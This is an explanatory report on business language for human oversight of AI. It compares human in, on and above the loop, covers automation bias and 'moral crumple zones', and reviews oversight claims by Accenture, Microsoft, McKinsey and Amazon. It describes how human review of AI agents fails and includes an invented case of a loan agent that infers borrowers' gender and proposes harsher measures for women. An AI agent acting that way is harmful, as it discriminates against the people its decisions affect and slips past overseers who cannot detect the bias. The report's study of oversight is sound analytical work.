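# How business describes human oversight of AI, and the criticism of "human in the loop"

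## What "human in the loop" means and where the phrase came from

"Human in the loop" is the usual name for an arrangement in which a person must approve or correct an automated system's output before it takes effect. Engineers used the phrase long before business did. Companies that sell or use artificial intelligence now apply it to almost any human involvement, and many cite it when customers, staff or regulators ask who is accountable for what an AI system does. Since 2025 some executives and consultancies have objected to the phrase and proposed others, such as "human in the lead", mostly because they say it gives workers a dull and subordinate part. Researchers and practitioners object that the phrase leaves unclear what the human can do or must answer for. A new slogan could improve workers' morale without making this any clearer.

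### One loan refusal, four arrangements

Suppose a bank uses a model to score personal loan applications, and an applicant asking for €8,000 scores below the bank's cut-off. If the bank keeps a human in the loop, the refusal is only a proposal. A credit officer reviews the score and the documents behind it, then confirms or changes the result before the bank sends a letter.

A bank with a human on the loop lets the system send the letter. An officer watches a dashboard or a queue of exceptions and can step in, for instance when refusals in one town jump overnight, though by then the applicant may already have her refusal. With a human above the loop (some writers say "over the loop"), a credit committee sets the cut-off and the largest loan the system may grant, and reviews the overall refusal and default rates every few months, but never looks at her application. If people are out of the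 loop altogether, the system refuses her and nobody approves, watches or reviews what it does.

These arrangements fail in different ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), describes approval of every decision as the strongest form of control and the slowest. When the volume is too high, reviewers start rubber-stamping, approving outputs without examining them. Monitoring is faster but depends on attention, which fades when alarms are rare or too frequent. Review from above works at any volume, but reviewers notice harm to an individual late. The textbook recommends combining the arrangements according to what is at stake, so that the bank's committee would approve the system, an officer would monitor routine cases, and a person would sign every decision above a certain sum. The combination is weakest at the handover,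 because staff may not know when a case should move up to a person.

### From remote machines to company policy

The loop was originally physical. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors as perhaps one of the earliest to show it. Sheridan's group worked on remotely operated machines and distinguished two ways of running them. In direct teleoperation, a person steers the machine's movements. In supervisory control, a computer steers while the person monitors it, takes over when necessary and reprograms it.

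The computer's part of the work is a loop in which a sensor takes a reading, a controller works out a response, an actuator moves the machine, and the movement changes the next reading. Sheridan's diagram extends this loop to a human supervisor. She receives the readings and sends instructions back to the same machine, so she is literally in the loop.

Her position gives her both information and control, and engineers of the period took care to keep the two apart. A designer can automate the watching, the acting, or both. Ordinary speech blurs the difference. Someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants to hear the news and does not usually expect to do anything about it. As Wilson and colleagues observe, the same words can therefore promise control or mere awareness. (They go further and argue that decision systems such as loan scoring contain no loop at all.)

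As automation spread through aircraft, vehicles and weapons, writers on those systems added the term "human on the loop", usually for a person who could intervene but did not have to. Speed was one reason for this arrangement. At a Brookings Institution event in 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide on a nuclear launch, or that AI should not intercept incoming missiles, where seconds matter. He said the hard cases were in between, such as when a bomber is approaching and there is no time to consult a person.

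In machine learning, the phrase has another meaning. A person labels examples or corrects the model's answers, and this input helps improve the model. Wilson and colleagues accept that this process is a loop, but nobody designed it to provide oversight. IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, an entry from the international engineering association, gives a single definition for control systems, simulation, machine learning and decision support, in which a person inside an automated process supplies judgement, validation or correction that the system cannot reliably produce. That definition is broad enough to include both a worker who labels photographs and a supervisor who can halt a machine.

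European policy took up the vocabulary in April 2019, when an expert group convened by the European Commission published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including "human agency and oversight", and named three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Human-in-command, the broadest of the three, covers supervision of the system's overall activity and effects, and the power to decide whether and when to use the system at all. It comes closest to what business writers now call "above the loop", although a manager who reviews monthly results does not necessarily have the power to withdraw the system.

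The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), still uses the three terms to explain oversight, and adds that they are not equivalent. It defines human in the loop as the AI making a suggestion and a person validating or correcting it before the action happens.

### Three jobs under one name

Companies use the phrase much more loosely. When Axios collected technology companies' uses of it in 2025, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, there was still no agreement on who the humans were or where they fitted in. Some companies already counted a person who types an instruction into a chatbot. An Anthropic spokesperson said that 57% of the AI use in the company's data looked like augmentation of human work and 43% like automation. Those figures describe what customers do with a product, but they don't show whether anyone can catch or reverse a mistake.

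Other examples in the Axios article involve a definite handover from the AI to a person. Operator was an early AI agent from OpenAI, meaning a system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. It could book a restaurant table or buy concert tickets, and it returned control to the user when a site required a password or card details. The pause protected sensitive information but did not require the user to check whether the agent had picked the right concert. Goldman Sachs described human "checkers" who look over AI output, especially in sensitive work, which is much closer to the strict meaning of "human in the loop".

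This variety reflects three different jobs, and the loan refusal shows how much they differ. Some people help train the model by cleaning and labelling past loan files or, for a chatbot, by scoring its answers so that later ones improve. Their work may have ended months before the applicant filled in her form, and they will never see that form. Other people approve decisions, as the credit officer does. A third group monitors the running system for faults across thousands of cases.

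A bank that employs only the labellers could correctly say that it has humans in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but none of them could have stopped this refusal. The officer who approves decisions could change it before it reached the applicant. An analyst who monitors the system might spot a pattern and have the decision reversed, but perhaps only after the applicant had lost the flat she wanted the money for.

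The timing of oversight matters to regulators too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight of a live system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is cheaper and sometimes the only practical option, but the harm may already have happened, and errors outside the sample may never be found.

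### Oversight, responsibility and accountability

Oversight is work that, under the EDPS's definition, requires at least one person to actively monitor the system's operations, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Responsibility is the loosest of these words. It can mean a task (the officer is responsible for reading the file) or a share in a result (the developers are partly responsible for a bad score), and several people can hold it at once. In the loan example, the officer oversees the system; the developers, the officer and the credit committee share responsibility; and the bank is accountable to the applicant.

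In 2019, the Commission's expert group made accountability a separate requirement from human oversight, covering audits and a route to redress for people harmed by a system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) likewise presents human oversight as one important control among the measures an organisation needs. A company that cites its human reviewers when asked about accountability has described a control but hasn't said who will explain a wrong decision or put it right.

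Darapaneni and colleagues test the difference on an invented case. A finance company uses an AI agent to manage existing loans. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes actions on doubtful accounts, such as freezing them or referring them to debt collectors. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break. The company doesn't record borrowers' gender, but the agent infers it from names and addresses. It proposes harsh measures more often for borrowers it classifies as women than for others with the same repayment risk. In the textbook's simulated records, the gap averages six percentage points. Darapaneni and colleagues built the gap into the data to show how an audit could find it, so it isn't evidence about real lenders.

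The reviewer approved the freezes, but Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the company remained accountable for the outcome because the review was a measure it had put in place. They treat her signatures as evidence against the design of the review, since a person working at that pace was unlikely to notice a bias that shows only across many accounts. They would fix the fault earlier, where the guess about gender entered the agent's proposals. Their argument fits the difference between a control and a duty, but it is not settled law. By their own account, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews its work.

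### Why a reviewer can be present and still fail

The invented reviewer has too little time, but research on automation suggests that more time would not solve every problem, because a machine's suggestion changes how people judge. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a suggestion and overlook the evidence against it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-generated rating on the standard scale for breast imaging. When the rating was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. A credit officer who checks a score from a model she did not build is unlikely to be in a stronger position than these specialists were.

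The bias is hard to detect from approval figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers could have stopped thinking, or the recommendations could have been mostly sound. An auditor would need to know what the officers would have decided alone to tell which. This is one reason the EDPS suggests that reviewers in some settings record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, also names the bias and requires that overseers be able to keep it in mind.

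The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that better machines can make the supervisor's job harder. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Since the operator cannot follow the computer's every step in real time, she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator also gets less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, yet she must take over in the situations the designers could not automate, which tend to be the difficult ones.

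The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 is a common example. The automation disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand. The EDPS attributes their failure to recover partly to their reliance on automated systems they understood poorly. A bank could face a less dramatic version of this problem if its officers approved model scores for five years and then had to assess applicants themselves during a recession that the model's data did not cover.

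The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human in a moral crumple zone shields the technology and the company behind it from much of the blame.

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. Although she was partly at fault, the case is still a crumple zone in Elish's sense because her share of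 the blame was out of proportion to her share of the control. Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through long stretches in which she had nothing to do.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Critics with different approaches list largely the same conditions for effective review. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on FedScoop, a news site about US government technology, argues that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. It adds that someone must have the power to suspend the system and must accept responsibility when things go wrong. The EDPS adopts similar conditions from academic work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning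 that the reviewer wants to prevent harm.

A reviewer's intentions matter, though they are difficult for an outsider to check. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI-supported decisions in hiring and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow a system built to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who has everything she needs to oversee the system may still approve a discriminatory refusal because she thinks her employer would want it.

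The remaining conditions can be phrased as five questions. The wording is this report's own and has no legal standing. Later sections apply the questions to each company and case.

1. Whom does the organisation name? The answer should be a person or a specific post. "Our experts review all decisions" leaves the applicant with nobody to ask for.

2. What can that person see? A credit officer who sees only a score and the word "refuse" has nothing to check it against. She needs the documents, some account of the model's limits, and enough expertise to use both. An explanation from the system may not be sufficient. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS cites, wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations led to significantly worse choices of antidepressant.

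3. How much time does that person have? The number of cases per reviewer per day is often the most useful figure a company could publish. It should be read against the difficulty of the decision, since a glance may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a car and is plainly not enough to judge whether someone can repay a loan.

4. Can that person stop the action? Formal authority is only part of the answer. Between 2014 and 2019 Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A reviewer needs a way to intervene before the decision takes effect, and an employer who will not punish her for using it.

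5. Who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong? The applicant always bears some of them. The question is whether the bank must also explain the refusal, correct it and pay for the damage, or whether the cost stops at the officer who clicked "approve".

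## Accenture: "humans in the lead, not humans in the loop"

Accenture is a consulting and technology-services company that advises other businesses on AI and supplies many of the people who install it. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, argued against the phrase "human in the loop" over the early months of 2026. On 20 January, at an Axios event in Davos during the World Economic Forum, she said the best case for the future of AI was "human in the lead". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Axios AM*, reported the next day that she wanted companies to drop the older phrase because, she said, it was "not inspiring to people to be a human in the loop".

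Business Chief's *Why Accenture CEO Julie Sweet Says AI Must be Human-Centric* has more of the interview. Around 2015 Accenture introduced robotic process automation, software that repeats routine clerical steps. Since then, Sweet said, its leaders had been managing more technology and fewer people. But she said companies were still "led by humans" and would win "by tapping into human creativity". Her "humans in the lead" evidently don't include every current manager. She said many companies had too many managers, for reasons unrelated to AI, and asked why anyone would build an agent to replace a manager the company didn't need.

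### The New Delhi speech

Sweet expanded on the idea at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February. She said that "humans in the lead, not humans in the loop" would determine the future, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Julie Sweet* (2026).

She began with a widely read 2013 Oxford study, which estimated that 47% of US jobs could be automated. Many people expected automation to ruin companies like Accenture. Accenture did automate thousands of jobs, she said, but it also grew from about 275,000 people and $29 billion in revenue to more than 750,000 people and $70 billion. She concluded that companies and countries prosper when they adopt new technology and use it to grow. In her view, advanced AI is more powerful, so companies will have to change their processes and jobs more deeply, but it is still "only a tool", and leaders decide how to use it.

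The history is weaker support than it sounds. Accenture sells automation, so its own headcount is little evidence about jobs at the companies that bought it. But the conclusion about leaders doesn't depend on the history. Someone chooses whether a bank uses a scoring model and for what, and Sweet argues that this choice matters more than the technology.

She also asked companies to keep creating entry-level jobs, which she called the only way to create future leaders. She said Accenture would hire more people into such jobs in 2026 than in 2025, with different skills and training. This is the most practical part of her case. A bank that stops hiring junior credit officers will eventually have nobody with enough experience to lead. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who get out of practice.

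The transcript runs several sentences together, but she appears to have warned the audience not to confuse the slogan with the way a company deploys AI responsibly. "Of course," she added, "all of our compliance programs have humans." On this reading, the slogan concerns who decides what the technology is for, which is a separate matter from having people in Accenture's controls. The Indian Express' *Sustained availability of entry-level jobs must be ensured* (2026) ended the quotation before she mentioned the compliance programmes, so its readers could easily take the slogan as her account of responsible deployment.

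Most of what she said in both places concerns morale. At Davos she objected to a phrase that makes people feel small, and in New Delhi she contrasted "a future of more" with headlines that predict fewer jobs and "less human relevance". Her complaint has some basis. In the Accenture survey that VandeHei and Allen cited alongside her remarks, only 20% said they felt like active co-creators in how AI changes their work. A new phrase may please the other 80% without giving them more say in those changes.

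Accountability is a much smaller part of the argument. Sweet said in New Delhi that leaders must hold themselves "individually and collectively accountable" for building a better future, which is a different duty from explaining to an applicant why the bank refused her loan.

### How the slogan acquired a second meaning

Accenture's marketing used the line both to raise morale and to make a claim about responsibility. One of its national home pages displays a version in which Sweet calls for a new narrative "to inspire people to paint the future", so the purpose there is still morale. *As AI Gets Smarter, Who Stays in Charge?*, a sponsored article in the Indian news outlet The Quint, states that people are responsible for AI systems, then immediately quotes Sweet's New Delhi line as her making that point. It also announces a panel discussion called "Humans in the Lead". The slogan had become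 a claim about responsibility within weeks of a speech in which Sweet apparently kept it separate from compliance.

The idea is older than Accenture's use of it. The European guidelines of 2019 already used the term "human-in-command". In 2022, the headline of *AI in the Loop*, an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reversed "human in the loop" and added that humans must remain in charge. Neither used Accenture's exact words. It is unclear who used them first, and Sweet's speeches don't show that she coined them.

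The company gave its fullest definition in March 2026, in a study with the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. *The age of co-intelligence* (Crowley, Close and colleagues, 2026) says that people keep the lead when they set direction and limits, question the AI's analysis, weigh trade-offs and take on "owning outcomes". The last item makes accountability part of the slogan. The paper adds that "intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not". A company can run a thousand more agents by paying for more computing, but it cannot so easily add people who understand what the agents did and can answer for it.

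This is a good reason to limit how much one person oversees. Yet Crowley and colleagues also look forward to a "10× enterprise", in which one person directs several AI systems and remains responsible for their outcomes. They expect AI agents to affect more than half of working hours across 18 industries. If accountability doesn't scale, giving each person more to account for makes the problem worse. In the Fortune article *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that in a badly designed company, one person could suddenly be responsible for a cascade of results they had not foreseen. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" would describe that person's position well.

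Crowley and colleagues recommend putting the strictest controls where decisions are both numerous and risky. They modelled a client with $60 billion in annual revenue and found that its sales department had the most to gain from agents and also one of the highest volumes of risk-sensitive decisions, such as pricing. They would therefore start with sales and design the oversight in advance. The approach is sensible, but by the definitions given earlier, most of it puts a human above the loop. Microsoft and McKinsey describe similar arrangements under their own slogans.

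### A stricter meaning of "in the lead"

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a conceptual paper from Massachusetts General Hospital, uses "human-in-the-lead" in a more demanding sense, in which the person does the work and the AI supports her. Li developed the idea without reference to Accenture, starting from tasks that people do entirely on computers but that AI still cannot reliably take over.

One of Li's examples is a treatment plan for a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. A model can read the scans as well as the oncologist, but the doctor has to talk with the patient and his family to learn what he understands and whether his daughter is voicing his wishes or her own grief. *Metis* is the Greek word for this kind of practical knowledge. Li distinguishes a lack of information, which more data can fix, from "equivocality", where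 people with the same facts disagree about what the facts mean. AI is good at reducing the first, but equivocality requires people to work out an answer they can accept and defend.

From this Li derives two roles for a human. In a *supervisory* role, the AI does the substantive work and a person approves or rejects the result, as in the usual human-in-the-loop design. In a *constitutive* role, the person's judgement is part of what makes the result a decision. For example, a diagnosis that a doctor signs may match an algorithm's output word for word, but only the doctor has staked her professional standing on it. When the human has this role, the AI analyses data, compares scenarios and writes drafts.

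Li argues that supervision fails for such tasks because a reviewer can't tell whether a recommendation is right without making the whole judgement again. She has to do this after the system has presented the question as settled, usually with less information than it used and under pressure to avoid delays. If she redoes the work, the machine has saved her little effort. Li expects that she will usually trust the recommendation instead, and cites research on automation bias. Li still considers a human in the loop appropriate for well-specified tasks with occasional odd cases.

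The distinction is useful, but Li offers no trial comparing the two arrangements, and some of the paper's examples complicate it. When several cancer centres used IBM's Watson for Oncology, doctors rejected as many as half of its recommendations because the advice did not account for patients' other illnesses or which drugs were available locally. Those doctors were reviewers, but they knew their patients and could have treated them without Watson. This suggests that independent knowledge may matter as much as whether the human or the AI goes first.

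Li also gives the example of a simple tax return, which software can prepare but someone must sign under penalty of perjury. The signer is accountable without having done the work. A person can therefore bear the consequences of a decision without being in the lead in practice, so a company that wants people to lead has to arrange for that as well as for accountability.

Li and Accenture also use the same words for nearly opposite arrangements. For Li, the human acts and the AI supports, whereas Crowley and colleagues have people "orchestrate" while AI "executes within clear constraints".

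### What would have to change in the loan refusal

Li places loan decisions on the border between what AI does well and what needs human judgement. A model can predict default with high accuracy, but a lender must also treat groups of applicants fairly, and mathematics doesn't determine what "fairly" means. Researchers have proved that if two groups default at different rates, a score that represents the same risk of default in both groups will produce different error rates unless the model predicts perfectly. It may, for example, rate reliable borrowers as risky more often in one group than in the other. Someone at the bank therefore has to choose between consistent scores and equal error rates, and defend the choice.

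To put the credit officer in the lead in Li's sense, the bank would have to reverse the order of work on the €8,000 loan application. She would receive the file without a verdict, read the documents, perhaps phone to ask about a gap in the applicant's income, and write down a provisional view. She would open the score only after that, and could use the model to test alternatives, such as a smaller loan over a longer period. She would treat the cut-off as one piece of evidence, make the decision herself, explain it in her own words and sign the letter to the applicant.

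Her employer would have to change too. If her manager counts how many files she closes, or asks her to justify every departure from the score, she will soon learn to follow the score. The credit committee would also need to tell her which kind of unfairness the bank most wants to avoid, since she can't decide that anew for each applicant.

All this costs money. If each file took her half an hour, she could decide 16 in an eight-hour day. The reviewer in Darapaneni and colleagues' invented finance company approved about 300 a day, which would take the bank roughly 19 officers. Their decisions would vary more than a model's and might not be fairer, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiments tended to put the company's interests first. A bank might reasonably let the system approve the easy cases and keep its officers for possible refusals. But the rule that sorts the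 cases would then determine who gets a person's attention, so somebody would have to be responsible for that rule too.

Under Accenture's definition, the bank could change much less. Its credit committee sets direction and limits, questions the overall figures, weighs risk against growth and accepts responsibility for the results. The system could still refuse the applicant without anyone reading her file, and the bank could say, with some justification, that humans were in the lead.

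Accenture's own research suggests that few companies are redesigning jobs for AI. Lewis Silkin's *The intelligence superhighway you need to unlock value from AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of another Accenture study, reports that more than 40% of executives say they are training employees to work with AI, while fewer than 10% are redesigning roles or responsibilities. Training might help the officer read the score, but her job would have to be redesigned for her to decide before seeing it.

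### Human review in Accenture's advice

Accenture's specialists still include human review in their designs. *How public-safety leaders can build trust in AI agents* (Slessor, Tang and Connolly, 2026), a paper for police and emergency services, uses the phrase "human in the lead", but its design depends on "human-in-the-loop triggers". These are conditions under which an agent must hand over to a person, including high-risk tasks, unfamiliar situations and any decision that affects someone's liberty. A dispatch agent could route routine calls by itself, but it would have to flag a high-risk incident for review before acting. The paper also describes software that drafts police reports from body-worn camera audio. An officer must review and approve each draft before submitting it.

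"Humans in the lead" therefore still relies on a human in the loop for the decisions that matter most. Slessor and colleagues know that this can fail. They imagine an agent that recommends releasing a dangerous person from custody because it has never seen a similar case, yet reports high confidence, and the officer on duty doesn't question it. They propose supporting the reviewer with monitoring, limits on what the agent can reach, and records of what it did, and write that "only then" can humans remain "meaningfully in the lead". This account of control is far more exact than anything in Sweet's speeches. The paper carries a notice that it expresses its authors' personal views and not Accenture's official position, so it is evidence of how the company's specialists think, but not of a company-wide rule.

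### The business behind the slogan

Accenture has a commercial interest in how people talk about humans and AI. It had almost 800,000 employees, most of them in lower-cost countries such as India and the Philippines, according to a Bloomberg report that Mint carried at the end of September 2026. It has traditionally sold clients teams of a few senior people and many junior ones. If AI can do much of the junior work, clients will need smaller teams. "Do you need that many humans?" asked Bryan Bergin, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen. By the time of the report, Accenture's shares had fallen 34% since the start of the year. Almost half of its revenue came from building software and connecting clients' systems, work that analysts at Susquehanna consider exposed to AI.

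Sweet disagrees with the pessimists and calls AI a "tailwind". Business Chief's *Why Julie Sweet Sees 'a Future of More' With AI Growth* reports $1.1 billion in new bookings for advanced AI work in the first quarter of Accenture's 2026 financial year, up 120% from a year earlier. Analysts doubted that such work was growing fast enough to replace what AI might take away.

The slogan puts people ahead of AI, which suits Accenture because it sells both AI and people's work. It can reassure employees who fear for their jobs and clients who wonder what they are paying for. But these advantages don't establish why Sweet chose the phrase, or that the claim is false.

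Accenture employees who want promotion have little choice about using AI. Sweet said on a podcast that anyone who wanted to be promoted had to work with the tools the company runs on (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things that we do’*, Fortune). She compared the rule to expecting staff to use a computer, which nobody would call coercion, and said Accenture had introduced it over three years. According to Business Chief, the Financial Times saw an internal email telling senior managers that the company was collecting data on their weekly log-ins to its AI tools and would consider only regular users for promotion.

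An employer can require staff to use a tool and still leave them in charge of the work they do with it. But log-ins are a poor measure of leadership, because they don't show whether a manager caught a bad recommendation or sensibly decided to do a task without AI. A company that wanted people to question the AI's output would have to reward them for doing so.

### The five questions

1. Whom does the organisation name? Sweet speaks of "humans" and "leaders". Crowley and colleagues go further and, according to Lichtenberg, suggest that companies may need a "chief agentic resources officer". Such an executive could answer for a bank's agents as a whole, but the refused applicant would still need someone who could answer for her file.

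2. What can that person see? The slogan gives no answer. Slessor and colleagues would keep a log of each agent's inputs, tools and intermediate decisions, with a summary in plain language. A credit officer could use such a log to find where a score went wrong, provided that she saw it before the letter went out.

3. How much time does that person have? "In the lead" sets no limit on the number of cases per person, and the "10× enterprise" would push that number up.

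4. Can that person stop the action? In Slessor and colleagues' design, command teams can pause or shut down an agent, and the dispatch agent cannot override an officer's decision to respond to a high-risk incident. The power that Sweet gives to leaders is broader and more distant. They decide how to use the tool, which doesn't mean that anyone can halt a particular refusal.

5. Who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong? Crowley and colleagues want humans to own outcomes, but their definition doesn't settle whether the owner is the company, the executive who approved the system or the employee on duty. Slessor and colleagues are blunter about who suffers. If the person whom the officer released from custody goes on to hurt someone, the consequences fall on the next victim and on the community that relied on the officer and the agent.

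## Microsoft, McKinsey and Amazon: one person overseeing the work of many agents

Accenture's slogan puts humans "in the lead" but sets no limit on how many AI agents one human can lead. Microsoft and McKinsey promote much the same kind of company, but both accept that there is a limit. Microsoft expects office work to follow the path of software development, where AI first suggested lines of code, then answered questions, and now does whole tasks. Software development is therefore a fair place to test the idea, and its records show who approved each change.

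### Microsoft's "agent boss"

Microsoft sells tools for building AI agents and also publishes the Work Trend Index, an annual study of office work. For the 2025 edition, it commissioned a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), the launch post of 23 April, introduced the "Frontier Firm", a company built around teams of humans and agents, with "a new role for everyone: agent boss".

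The study, Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), describes three phases on the way to such a company. First, AI helps people do their existing work faster. Agents then join teams as "digital colleagues" and carry out specific tasks at a person's direction. In the last phase, which Microsoft labels "Human-led, agent-operated" in a graphic, people set the direction for agents that run entire business processes, "checking in as needed". In a supply chain, for example, agents would handle the logistics from end to end, while people guided the system, dealt with exceptions and looked after suppliers. The people in this example are mostly above the loop, but they are in the loop for exceptions.

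Microsoft defines an agent boss as someone who builds agents, delegates work to them and manages them. It wants everyone, "from the boardroom to the front line", to think like an agent boss, and says that in a Frontier Firm even entry-level staff are managers from their first day because they manage AI. The rest of the definition is about working smarter and taking control of one's career. Like Sweet's phrase, the term describes workers' role more flatteringly. Microsoft gives the example of a startup that gave a junior marketer AI to run whole campaigns instead of hiring a marketing chief. This was a good opportunity for the junior marketer, but it left the startup without an experienced person in that post to notice a bad campaign.

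Microsoft proposes that companies work out a "human-agent ratio" for each role, function or project. It gives no figure because it expects the right ratio to differ from task to task. It warns that having too few agents per person wastes capacity, while having too many leaves the person unable to exercise judgement, which puts the business at risk and may burn the person out.

The survey suggests that many people are already near that point. About 80% of respondents said they lacked the time or energy to do their work. Microsoft presents this as a reason to use agents, but the same people would have to supervise them. The plan works only if the agents save more time than it takes to supervise them.

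The 2025 study advises companies to treat agents like team members and "assign ownership responsibilities", which could mean giving each agent a human owner or giving the agent duties of its own. It doesn't name anyone as answerable for an agent's error.

The next edition, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), deals with accountability more directly. Its main text mentions neither the agent boss nor the ratio. It says that people should now "own the outcomes" and that companies need a disciplined way of "holding humans accountable for the work that agents execute". Microsoft reasons that one wrongly approved output is manageable, but that the risk compounds when many bad outputs get through. The number of active agents in Microsoft 365 had grown fifteenfold in a year.

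Microsoft then asks companies three questions: who reviews the agents' performance, who may change the processes they run, and how a local success spreads to the rest of the organisation. It leaves the answers to each company and divides the work among employees, leaders, IT and security. It doesn't ask who must explain a mistake to a customer. Many companies have not fully answered even the first question. In the survey, 25% of the most advanced AI users said their organisation had documented, repeatable standards for agents' work and for handing it over to people, compared with 14% of other users.

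### McKinsey's people "above the loop"

The management consultancy McKinsey says in *The agentic organization* that, in its experience, two to five people can already oversee 50 to 100 agents that together run a complete process, such as taking on a new customer or closing the books. That is 10 to 50 agents per person. A second McKinsey article, *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, imagines one manager with a small team orchestrating hundreds of agents.

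McKinsey gives no error rates for these teams. The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much work it takes to supervise them, because one agent may make three decisions a day and another thirty thousand. If two people split 100 agents equally, each would have less than ten minutes per agent in an eight-hour day, however many decisions the agent had made.

McKinsey places people mostly "above the loop", where they steer results instead of reading the agents' decisions. It puts them back in the loop "where human contact matters" or for critical decisions such as legal review. Compliance officers would write policies and watch for outliers instead of checking line by line. Other agents would do much of the checking, with "critic agents" challenging outputs and "guardrail agents" enforcing the rules. McKinsey wants enough oversight to manage risk "without pulling agents back to human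 speed", but it concedes that people's capacity for oversight will ultimately limit the number of agents a company can use.

One of its examples is a bank where an underwriting agent tailors mortgage offers, compliance agents check them against bank policy, and people supervise the whole process. If such a bank received the €8,000 loan application, a supervisor looking at overall results might well notice a gap between men and women. But if the agent refused the applicant because it had misread her payslip, the refusal would look like any other, and a supervisor who looked only at outliers would never open the file.

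McKinsey doesn't use its own phrase consistently. In its podcast episode *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn’t—yet*, senior partner Alexis Krivkovich said that a human in the loop does some pieces of a process while agents do others. With a human above the loop, agents do most or all of the core work and the human provides "judgment on top". Her example was McKinsey's work helping the American Arbitration Association redesign how it handles disputes. Agents trained on closed cases assemble a timeline, review the facts, consider both sides and reach a summary decision. A person then looks at the whole process and considers whether they agree.

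That person still decides case by case, so she is in the loop by the usual definition. A client who asks for people "above the loop" could get someone who considers every case or none.

McKinsey is more specific than Microsoft about accountability. It says that humans hold "final accountability", which *Accountability by design* divides in two. People who use an agent to support their own work are accountable for its output, so a marketing manager is accountable for the AI-written emails she approves. Responsibility for the agent's accuracy and safeguards lies with those who build, train or tune it. McKinsey expects the two duties to merge when agents work more independently, and it wants at least one human role in every domain to oversee how the company deploys them.

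This would give an injured customer somewhere to start, but McKinsey wants clear lines of accountability so that somebody makes sure the agents improve after a failure. Its scheme includes little about explaining the failure to the customer or compensating them.

The same article warns that companies will quickly lose their best people if they reduce them to "merely performing quality assurance on AI outputs". Sweet made a similar objection to "human in the loop". The point may well be right about morale, but somebody still has to find the errors. A company that treats checking as work for people who couldn't get anything better can't also rely on the checkers as its main safeguard.

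### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, asked engineers to attend the 10 March session of a weekly meeting that was normally optional.

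Ars Technica's 2026 article *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which the Financial Times had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had wide effects. It listed changes made with generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", among the contributing factors.

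According to the newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. As reported, the rule applied to Amazon's retail business, didn't cover AI-assisted changes by senior engineers, and didn't define "AI-assisted".

In a public statement, Amazon called reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon had also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need this sign-off. By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed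 the incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

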